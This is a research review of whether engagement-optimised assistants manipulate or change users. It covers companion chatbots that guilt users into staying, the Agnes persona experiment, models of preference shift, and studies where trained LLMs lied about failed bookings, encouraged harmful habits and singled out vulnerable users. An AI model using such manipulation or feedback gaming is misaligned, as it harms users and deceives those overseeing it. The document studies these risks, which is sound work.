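A conversation that begins with a practical request can become personal. *EUDAIMONIA* cites *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit alleging that a teenager first used ChatGPT for homework, then began confiding in it, and eventually asked it for help with suicide.

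### What happens when the user says goodbye

Experiments give clearer evidence about one tactic, holding users back as they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied apps whose chatbots act as friends or partners. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

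The researchers then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and said goodbye. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the chatbots' answers to the goodbye used emotional pressure to delay the user's departure. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never used emotional pressure.

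Rates among the other five ranged from 59% at PolyBuzz to 13.5% at Chai. Chai's low rate is a little surprising, since the company had published a method for selecting replies that keep people talking. The audit cannot explain the differences, because the researchers did not know how each company had trained or instructed its chatbots. It does suggest that building a companion, or even rewarding long conversations, does not inevitably produce a chatbot that tries to keep users from leaving.

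To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then had to send a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's answer to the farewell | Further messages from the user | Further seconds in the chat |
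|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| A role-played attempt to hold the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that Jessie needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Every tactic made conversations longer, in both time and number of messages. The hint had the largest effect, producing almost 16 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye.

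Participants sent more messages but did not enjoy the chat more. They rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's answer, including whether it would be fun to continue. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the additional messages after all five tactics, but not the additional time, which fits short, irritated replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increases. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint directly with a neutral goodbye. After a 15-minute chat, average enjoyment on a 100-point scale was 56.8 with the hint and 57.7 with the neutral goodbye, a difference well within chance. Curiosity was 67.7 with the hint and 52.5 without it. The hint added about as many messages after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so its effect did not depend on a long acquaintance.

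The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message. In 75.4% of them, the user said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and some tried to reassure Jessie. These conversations would have counted as successes if the only measure were whether the user kept writing.

Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, imagines an exhausted employee who has until morning to write a report about an error at work, and who tells an assistant several times that they don't want to do it. The assistant treats each refusal as a reason to find a better argument, and finally remarks that "you're still here, talking with me". The employee gives in, finishes the report in half an hour and feels rather proud. The scene is fiction and the paper has no data, but it illustrates how a conversation can go on longer than the user wants,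 even when it stays on the original request. It also illustrates why resistance in the moment doesn't settle whether the longer conversation was bad for the user, since the report may have saved the employee's job.

The farewell experiments are limited because researchers paid participants to chat and told them when to say goodbye. Part of the difference is also ordinary etiquette, since a promise of one more thing almost requires an answer, while a neutral goodbye closes the conversation. Even the hint added less than a minute and a half.

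In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app and showed each of them one of the farewells. Pleading and physical restraint made people much more inclined to stop using the app, with average scores of 70 and 74 out of 100, against 46 for a neutral message. The hint scored 43, which was not significantly different from neutral. If real users react the same way, companies that check only whether people come back might not notice a problem with the hint, even though it adds the most messages.

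### The Agnes AI experiment

People open companion apps to talk, so they may respond differently from people who want a job done. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Agnes AI, a general assistant from a company in Singapore. Agnes answers questions, chats, and makes images, videos, slides and reports. In December 2025, the platform randomly assigned 9,586 new users to a warm persona (4,865 users) or a neutral one (4,721 users) for 18 days.

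Both personas ran on the same language model, with about 8 billion parameters, and differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that guide every reply. The warm prompt instructed the model to acknowledge the user's intent or feelings before answering, use "we", and ask how the user felt the conversation was going. The neutral prompt instructed it to put the answer first, use few words, and solve problems without "unnecessary emotional processing".

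The researchers counted rounds, each of which consists of a user's message and whatever the assistant sends before the next one. A gap of 30 minutes marked a new session. They also sorted the users' messages into three kinds: carrying out a task, socialising, and seeking knowledge. This allowed them to measure how mixed a conversation was, with a quantity they call user intent entropy. If *t*, *s* and *k* are the shares of a user's messages that concern tasks, socialising and knowledge, then

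entropy = −(*t* ln *t* + *s* ln *s* + *k* ln *k*) / ln 3,

where a kind that doesn't occur contributes zero. Dividing by ln 3 puts the result on a scale from 0, when all the messages are of one kind, to 1, when the three kinds are equally common.

Suppose the applicant sends ten messages: seven give instructions about the letter, two are about their worries and one asks how employers read applications. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three entropy terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 0.802. Dividing by ln 3, or 1.099, gives an entropy of 0.73. If all ten messages had been about the letter, the entropy would have been 0.

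Entropy measures how mixed the messages are, but not which kind is most common. A session with seven messages about worries, two about the letter and one about employers would also score 0.73. Entropy would fall to 0 if the applicant abandoned the letter and only chatted. A rise in entropy therefore shows that a conversation has broadened, but not that it has moved away from the request.

#### Overall effects

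Over the 18 days, users with the warm persona had 24.2% more rounds than those with the neutral one. They spent 10.6% more time in the chat, started 8.1% more sessions and received 12.3% more files. Their intent entropy was 5.8% higher. For the average user, these differences are small in absolute terms: about two more rounds, a fifth of a file more, and entropy 0.015 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

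The experiment had no group with an ordinary persona, so the warm instructions may have lengthened conversations or the terse ones may have shortened them. The prompts also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show that warmth alone caused the result. A reply that explains more, for instance, gives the user more to respond to.

#### Effects by opening request

Li and colleagues also divided users by the first message of their first session. Users wrote this message before seeing a reply from either persona, so the persona could not have influenced it. The changes below compare the warm persona with the neutral one in that first session. An asterisk marks changes that the paper reports as statistically significant at the 5% level.

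| Opening message | Users | Rounds | Duration | Intent entropy | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 3,960 | +0.7% | +6.5% | +3.7% | +2.5% |
| Social | 3,248 | +16.0%* | +10.8%* | +9.2%* | +2.8% |
| Knowledge | 1,884 | +15.9%* | +17.2%* | +1.5% | +18.7%* |

People who opened with a social message talked for longer and about a wider mix of things, and they moved between kinds of message in more varied ways. They did not receive significantly more files. People who came for knowledge also talked for longer, but their messages did not become more mixed. There was weak evidence that they were more likely to follow one message with another of the same kind. They received more files, so at least some of the extra conversation may have been productive.

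For users who began with a task, the experiment found no significant effect on any measure in the first session. This is encouraging for the cover-letter case, where the worry is that a friendly assistant will turn a three-minute job into a long chat. But the result doesn't rule out an effect on these users, because the 95% confidence interval for session duration runs from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 16%, which includes the increase among social users. Most of the paper's examples of task requests are also for images or videos, while academic help and creative writing are classed as knowledge, so a request to shorten a letter might have been put in either group.

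The statistical significance of the results for rounds and files also calls for some caution. The researchers used Poisson regression, and their margins of error match the standard calculation, which assumes that a count's variance equals its mean. A few users sent very many messages, so the variance in rounds was about 160 times the mean. A separate analysis without this assumption still finds increases in rounds and files across all users, but Li and colleagues report no such analysis for the three groups. Judging from their published averages and standard deviations, chance could account for the increase in files among knowledge seekers. The results for duration don't depend on this assumption.

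Some of the rise in entropy may come from how the researchers classified messages. They used software to group similar messages and a language model to label the groups. Thanks and short answers such as "Yes, please." were counted as socialising. If the warm assistant offers to make the letter more formal and the applicant replies "Yes, please.", the session counts as more mixed even though the subject is still the letter. Human reviewers agreed with 83.9% of the labels for first sessions, and errors were about equally common under both personas. But that check concerned how sessions began, and entropy also depends on the messages that follow.

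#### Later sessions

The warm persona had a clearer effect on whether people came back. After the first session, the warm group had 12.2% more sessions that opened with a task and 49.4% more that opened with a social message. The increase in knowledge sessions was not significant. Social sessions started from a low base, and the share of users who had at least one later social session rose by only 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for task sessions.

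Task sessions and social sessions both increased, so on average the warm persona did not appear to draw people away from practical work; they added social use to it. Some users could still have turned from tasks to conversation while others did the opposite, since these shifts could cancel out in the average.

The effect on intent entropy also appeared to grow, from 4.6% in the first six days to 56.3% in the next six and 51.9% in the last six. At least part of this growth may reflect more people returning, rather than conversations broadening as people got used to the assistant. The analysis includes every user in every period, even those who sent no messages and so had no mixture of intents to measure. If these users are counted as having zero entropy, the average will rise whenever more people return, even if each conversation is as focused as before. The effect on time spent, by contrast,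 shrank from 9.3% to 2.6%.

#### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment shows that an assistant's manner can affect how much people use it, so a company that selects for engagement has a reason to favour the warmer version. But the company behind Agnes wrote the warm persona as a prompt and did not train it to maximise conversation length, so the experiment doesn't show how far an assistant would go if training rewarded long sessions directly. One of the researchers works for that company, although some results are commercially inconvenient, such as extra conversation that costs money to provide and produces no more files.

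A file also doesn't prove that the user got what they wanted. Someone may receive five images because all five are useful or because the first four were wrong. Li and colleagues state that neither the number of files nor the number of separate goals attached to them establishes success.

A change of topic is different from a change of preference. An applicant who answers a question about their worries has changed topic, but may still think the best reply is a short letter with nothing important missing. Another applicant may keep asking about letters while coming to value praise over useful criticism, and their intent entropy would stay at zero. To tell these applicants apart, researchers would need to compare how each judges replies before and after using the assistant, but the Agnes experiment recorded only what users did.

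## Why changing the user can score better than serving the request

An engagement metric counts a user's minutes the same whether or not the user's standards have changed. If users spend more time with an assistant after their standards change, replies that change those standards will raise the metric. A company that trains or selects on the metric may then produce an assistant that writes such replies.

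The computer scientist Stuart Russell made an early version of this argument about social media in *Human Compatible* (2019). The algorithms that choose posts are typically designed to maximise clicks. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, Russell wrote that the way to do this is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable, not simply to show people what they like to click on. It is easier to find items that a predictable person will click on, and Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, also quote Russell's claim in the book that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to get more reward.

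Even if changed users do click more, the system may show them the content that changes them simply because it gets clicks right away. Extreme posts, for example, may get plenty of clicks on the day they appear. A system that maximised today's clicks would then show them even if they left everyone's views untouched, and any change in the users would be a by-product. To find out whether the change in users explains the system's choice, one would have to ask whether it would still choose the same content if that content changed nobody.

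### A model in which the user can change

Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, turned the argument into a mathematical model, which they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the system observes the situation, takes an action and receives a reward according to a fixed rule. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the rule depends on the person, and the system's actions can change the person.

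At step *t*, the situation is *s*ₜ, the person's cognitive state is θₜ, and the system takes action *a*ₜ. The probability of each possible next situation and next cognitive state is

*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ).

For an assistant, *s* might be the cover letter and the conversation so far, and *a* the next reply. The cognitive state θ is broader than a preference and covers anything that affects how the person judges that reply, including beliefs and moods. A person in state θ scores the step as *R*(θ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), and may score the same step differently in another state.

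The total therefore depends on whose scores count. One option is to have the person score each step as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting total the real-time reward:

*U* = Σ *R*(θₜ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), summed over the steps *t* = 0, 1, …, *H* − 1.

*H* is the horizon, the number of steps that count towards the total. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning maximise something close to real-time reward, because a click reflects what the user wants at the time of clicking. Minutes spent in a conversation likewise reflect what the user wants at the time.

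Real-time reward can favour changing the user, even though it sounds respectful of them. In an example from the paper, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing one makes him a believer, who rates being shown another at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state.

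| Steps that count | Always show conspiracy theories | Always leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The first step scores −100 because the original Bob still judges it. Every later step scores 100, so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the better strategy when there are at least three steps. No strategy is best by the standards of both the original Bob and the Bob who believes the theories. Over ten steps, the original Bob would give −1,000 to the conspiracy theories and 100 to being left alone, while the believer would give them 1,000 and −1,000 respectively.

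Someone might object that the numbers were chosen to produce this result. If the original Bob hates the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his penalty for the first step should grow with the number of steps to come. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own scores so that the change still gives the higher total, and the two could keep raising their numbers in response to each other. They also acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether scores from a person's different selves can be added together. Minutes are easy to add up, so an engagement metric combines them without settling this dispute. On the company's dashboard, ten minutes from the changed user count five times as much as two minutes from the original one, although nobody has decided that they are worth five times as much.

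The model does not determine whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad it did and wants more nudges. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer and not of the conspiracy theories. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the model and argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

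### The arithmetic for an assistant

In a hypothetical example of how this incentive could work, a user comes to an assistant only to get tasks done, such as shortening a cover letter. They spend 3 minutes per session with a quick assistant, but lose patience with a chatty one and leave after 2. Each session with the chatty assistant has a 10% chance of making them want company, and from then on they spend 10 minutes on every session with it.

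The chance that the user is still task-minded at the start of session *k* is 0.9^(*k* − 1). If the assistant is always chatty, the expected length of that session is 10 − 8 × 0.9^(*k* − 1) minutes, and the expected total over *n* sessions is 10*n* − 80(1 − 0.9^*n*) minutes. If it is always quick, the total is 3*n* minutes.

| Sessions | Always quick (minutes) | Always chatty (minutes) | Chance that the chatty assistant has changed the user |
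|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 4.8 | 19% |
| 3 | 9 | 8.3 | 27% |
| 4 | 12 | 12.5 | 34% |
| 10 | 30 | 47.9 | 65% |

The quick assistant collects more minutes over three sessions, but the chatty one is ahead over four and collects 60% more over ten. Since the chatty assistant collects fewer minutes from every task-minded user, its whole advantage comes from changing users. If task-minded users spent 4 minutes on chatty replies instead of 2, the chatty assistant would lead from the first session, and the change in users would be a by-product.

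Which assistant was better depends on whether the user is task-minded or company-minded when judging. Suppose that minutes measure how much the user likes a session, and that a company-minded user would still spend 3 minutes on a quick reply. Ten quick sessions are then worth 30 by either standard, while ten chatty ones are worth 20 by the task-minded standard and 100 by the company-minded one. The expected total of 47.9 matches neither standard, because some sessions are scored by one and some by the other.

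Even a small chance of changing the user can make chattiness score better if the company counts enough sessions. Over ten sessions, a chance of just over 3% per chatty session is enough. Over a hundred sessions, about 0.3% is enough. A researcher who read a few transcripts would probably not notice an effect of that size.

If an assistant can tell which users have changed, it needs fewer sessions for chatting to score better than quick replies. Suppose it is chatty in the first of three sessions, then stays chatty if the user has changed and otherwise switches to quick replies. The expected total is 2 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for an assistant that is always quick. Memory of past chats helps an assistant serve each user better, but it could also help the assistant tell which users are worth chatting to.

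However, the totals would be the same if the user had just got into the habit of staying. The incentive is to cause any change that makes sessions longer, and a shift in what the user wants is only one such change.

### Why nobody has to intend it

An assistant can learn the chatty strategy without planning to change users, and without its developer wanting it to. Suppose the developer trains the assistant to maximise the total minutes each user spends with it over ten sessions. At first its behaviour varies at random, so it is sometimes chattier than usual. Users who get the chattier version spend more minutes on average, so training makes chattiness more likely. This can happen even if the training data doesn't record why the totals rose.

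Selection between versions can have the same effect even when each version is trained only on immediate results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with very simple tests. In one, a program had to predict two random numbers that were zero on average, so the best prediction for both was zero. The researchers added a loophole that made one number easier to predict at the next step if the program's prediction for the other was above 0.5. Ordinary training, which reduces only the error in the current prediction, did not teach the program to use the loophole.

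The researchers then trained several copies of the program side by side. At regular intervals, they replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and slightly altered the training settings. With this selection step, the programs often learned to exploit the loophole. The measure of success had not changed, but the selection step compared results over a longer period, so it could reward a program for making its future task easier.

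Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news feed. Recommendations changed users' interests by design, so some drift was inevitable. Adding selection made those interests drift earlier, faster and further.

A company that keeps running A/B tests and releasing the winners is doing something similar, with fewer versions and fewer rounds. Whether it favours a version that changes users depends on how much of the change its tests capture. Suppose the company compares the quick and chatty assistants for one week, as Meta typically did when testing versions of its AI characters. Among people who visit once a week, the chatty assistant gets a third fewer minutes and loses. Among people who visit daily, it wins by 35%, with 28.3 minutes against 21. The company might conclude that frequent users like conversation, even though they all arrived wanting a quick reply.

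Such tests can also reward a change in who uses the product. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. Similarly, an assistant that drove task-minded users away could raise the average session length as effectively as one that changed them. The company could detect the departures by counting the users still active in each group, but that count would not show whether those who stayed had changed.

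### How the horizon changes the incentive

In the invented case, the better strategy depends on how many sessions count toward the score. Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter horizon can remove some kinds of influence and encourage others, so training on one session or one reply at a time is not necessarily safest.

A short horizon helps when influence takes time. If it takes five conversations to change someone, an assistant trained to maximise reward only one conversation ahead can't learn the strategy by trying it out. A short horizon also helps when influence lowers reward at first and raises it later, as it does with Bob and with the chatty assistant.

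Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible states, a certain action moves them irreversibly from the first to the second, and chance plays no part. If the best available long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, and the horizon is long enough, every strategy that maximises real-time reward will bring about the change. The invented case involves chance, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the reasoning is similar. A changed user yields 10 minutes a session and an unchanged one 3, so over enough sessions the early losses hardly matter.

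Training over a longer horizon helps when influencing users raises engagement at first but lowers it later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click but disappoints users, who then trust the system less. Training on immediate clicks favours clickbait, while training over a longer period can teach the system to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They warn that longer horizons could also let a system learn to make its users addicted, which takes longer than getting a click.

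Lengthening the horizon can first create and then remove the incentive to influence the person. In one constructed example, influence is the best strategy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. The same pattern might apply to an assistant if its users who wanted company eventually got bored and left.

#### What a short horizon leaves in place

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested a method that trains a system only on the reward for its next action. An overseer adds to that reward an estimate of how useful the action will be later, so that the system still works towards longer-term goals. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. With the new method it did not learn to do this, because its reward for writing the tests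 did not include the reward it later got for passing them.

The method works against strategies that need at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot fix sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can earn a high rating.

The timing of a rating matters too. Under real-time reward, the original Bob judges the first conspiracy theory, so influencing him does not improve the score if only one step counts. If he gives his rating after the system has acted, he rates it as a believer. Showing him the conspiracy theory then scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10, so influence scores better even with a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback is closer to this second arrangement, since people rate a reply after reading it. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive to accept a lower score now to get a user who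 gives higher scores later, but not the incentive to sway the person who is about to give the rating.

Removing the incentive to change users does not prevent the change either. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that even recommenders that optimise only for the short term can shift preferences systematically. For example, the chatty assistant that task-minded users spend 4 minutes with would score best in a comparison over one session, and would still go on to change what users want.

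#### Horizons are getting longer

Some companies already train on longer-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that Pinterest has deployed in several parts of its service. The system combines immediate engagement with rewards for longer-term behaviour, including deeper sessions and using Pinterest for things beyond a person's established interests. In A/B tests, it consistently improved measures of engagement and retention. Rewarding new uses comes close to rewarding a change in the user, although many people would be glad to discover a new hobby. The rewards also account for patterns of negative engagement, which is an advantage of training on longer-term results.

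Research on assistants is moving from single replies to whole conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) lists several recent projects that train assistants in multi-turn conversations with simulated users. Some of them reward the conversation as a whole, with a separate language model as judge. A conversation is still shorter than the ten sessions in the invented case, and a judge that scores task completion creates a different incentive from one that counts minutes.

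### Training on simulated users

An assistant can, in principle, score higher by influencing the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated whether language models actually learn to do this in training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards that had already had safety training and mostly behaved well, and trained it further in four settings.

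| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels tempted by something harmful, such as drinking or gambling | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
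| Politics | Asks about a political topic in a way that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising. In the advice setting, they measured harm by how often simulated users took the harmful action. In the other settings, GPT-4o-mini judged whether replies contained behaviour such as lying about a booking or encouraging a harmful habit.

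Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Three models of different sizes from Google's Gemma 2 family also learned it. But every simulated user in these runs gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, particularly for people discussing their problems with a therapist.

The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Vulnerable users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits, while the others preferred sound advice. The model saw background notes that described the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while behaving appropriately with the rest. It also learned to do this when the notes did not describe the vulnerable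 users as gullible.

This is the same kind of strategy as in the three-session example, where the assistant chats only to those who respond. It is hard to detect with averages. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored no worse than the original. Adding safety training and filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped only in some settings and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

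The advice setting is closest to the incentive argument because the model's reply affects what the user does, which in turn affects later ratings. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who took the harmful action had a good experience, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Those users rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The result shows that training can lead a model to get high ratings by changing what the user does, but not how often this is possible in ordinary use.

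The study also provides little evidence about long horizons, because its conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer horizons improve. This follows from the theory, but their experiments don't test it.

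#### Which models learn to exploit users

A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), found that the outcome depends on both the model and the setting. The researchers trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable, and the researchers measured how much worse each model behaved towards them than towards the others.

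Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Larger models became more cautious when the instructions cast them as a therapist and explicitly described the user as vulnerable. But they were also better at detecting from users' writing style that they wanted validation, and at exploiting it. The protective effect of size reappeared only when the researchers removed those differences in style.

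Safety training also mattered. Two models without it exploited vulnerable therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models the same size as those two did so little or not at all. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this to their training method, which compared five replies to the same message and so could reinforce only what the model was already fairly likely to write. Williams and colleagues picked the best conversations from a much larger pool, where a rare harmful reply had a better chance of being selected.

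The models could get high ratings without harming anyone. In the therapy and advice settings, some larger models earned high ratings with little harmful advice, and replies that asked the user a question tended to score higher. So in the cover-letter example, asking about the applicant's worries might raise the rating whether or not it changes what the applicant wants.

#### How far the results carry over to real users

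Simulated users have weaknesses that people may not share. For example, *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) points out that simulated users may go along with an assistant's mistakes, and that training can exploit this to win their approval without completing the task. Eshuijs and colleagues found low agreement between their simulated ratings and those of a second language model. Some strategies in these experiments might therefore fail with real people, and others that work on real people might never appear.

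Real user signals can also be exploited. Nie and colleagues report that Meta found models that predict these signals unsuitable for direct use as a reward. Users often skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, a pattern similar to the one in hearts that had taught Meta AI to say goodbye too often. After an unsuccessful experiment, Meta used the predictions only to help rank possible training examples. These flaws came from when users pressed the button, so a model could exploit them without changing what users wanted.

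Williams and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They call what they observed "feedback gaming", because the model exploited flaws in how users gave feedback. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in a user's preferences or values. Each simulated user had one short conversation, starting from a prepared description, so none could come back a week later wanting something else. The experiments show that language models can learn to game the feedback of simulated users, but they don't show that models cause lasting change in real ones. We therefore can't use them to judge whether the 10% chance in the invented case is realistic.

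## Whether using an assistant changes what people want

The Agnes experiment recorded only behaviour, but in several other trials researchers asked people about their preferences before and after they used an assistant. The questions were mostly about emotional support and personal advice. People's answers often changed, but most of the changes were small, and many could have happened without any change in the standard people use to judge replies.

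### After a five-minute conversation

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two online experiments on whom people want to talk to about their feelings. Participants described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them partners at random, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The researchers gave the AI and the human partners the same instructions to listen supportively. After five minutes of text chat, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger the next time they had a significant emotional experience.

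Among the 944 people in the analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The partner affected this choice whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human.

Most participants had wanted an AI from the start, so this gap of almost 25 points doesn't by itself show that the AI won people over. The paper's counts of their first choices support a different conclusion.

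| Partner in the conversation | Chose an AI beforehand | Chose an AI for next time | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |

Most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and then became more willing to choose one. The changes are approximate because the two questions were worded slightly differently. Assignment was also not perfectly random. The software switched participants to the AI if it found no human partner within three minutes, and more conversations in the human group failed for technical reasons.

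People's beliefs about their partners changed too. Participants initially expected a human to be more judgmental than an AI, but after talking to a human, they rated humans 1.23 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale. After talking to an AI, they rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected. Those who had originally wanted a human rated the AI's support about as high as people who wanted an AI had expected it to be.

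This looks more like learning than a change of standard. Someone who discovers that a restaurant is better than they thought may go back more often without their taste in food changing. Similarly, a person can keep wanting a supportive, non-judgmental listener but change their mind about who is likely to be one.

Initial preferences also affected how people judged the conversation. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the human partners only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. An automated judge's empathy scores for the AI's replies did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and people who had not. Replies of similar quality can therefore get a higher rating from someone who already wants an AI. This is part of the incentive to change users, although the experiment does not show that an assistant can make someone want an AI.

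### After a month of daily use

Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI. A 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI and MIT reported other results from the same trial, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence about its participants.

The analysis covers 981 people who talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or any combination of these.

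Over the month, the share who chose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. More than twice as many people still chose a human than an AI at the end. The change depended heavily on what people had talked about.

| Assigned topic | Chose an AI: before → after | Change (points) | Chose a human: before → after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
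| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% → 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% → 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% → 81.6% | −1.5 |

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the overall rise could partly reflect something else that happened that month. Comparing topics largely avoids this problem. People in the non-personal group also talked to ChatGPT every day, but they became no more inclined to take personal issues to an AI. This result counts against the idea that any regular use of an assistant makes people want its company. The job applicant might therefore edit a cover letter every day for a month without coming to see ChatGPT as a confidant. But the result concerns only one kind of preference, and the survey also asked about six other situations, such as getting help with a task, where practical conversations would have been more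 likely to change someone's mind.

The open-ended group is the closest to ordinary use. Only 9.6% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet its shift towards AI was about four-fifths as large. The shift was therefore not proportional to the amount of emotional conversation. A few personal conversations may be enough to cause a shift, or they may matter more when people start them unprompted.

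The personal group was more interested in AI before the trial began, when 31.6% of them chose an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, chance would rarely produce such a large difference. One possible reason is that different kinds of people remained in each group. Many people dropped out or missed too many tasks or surveys, so the analysis includes fewer than two-fifths of the 2,539 who enrolled. After Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. The adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups.

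#### Which behaviours went with the change

The researchers used language models to label 13 behaviours in the conversations, such as showing empathy or disclosing feelings. They tested whether people whose conversations contained more of a behaviour were more likely to choose an AI at the end, controlling for their initial preference and assigned topic. An increase of one standard deviation in how often ChatGPT validated the user's feelings was associated with 1.98 times the odds of choosing an AI. The odds ratios for expressing affection and empathy were 1.80 and 1.79. ChatGPT's empathy was also the strongest predictor of not choosing a human. ChatGPT asking for personal information was the only behaviour that predicted neither choice.

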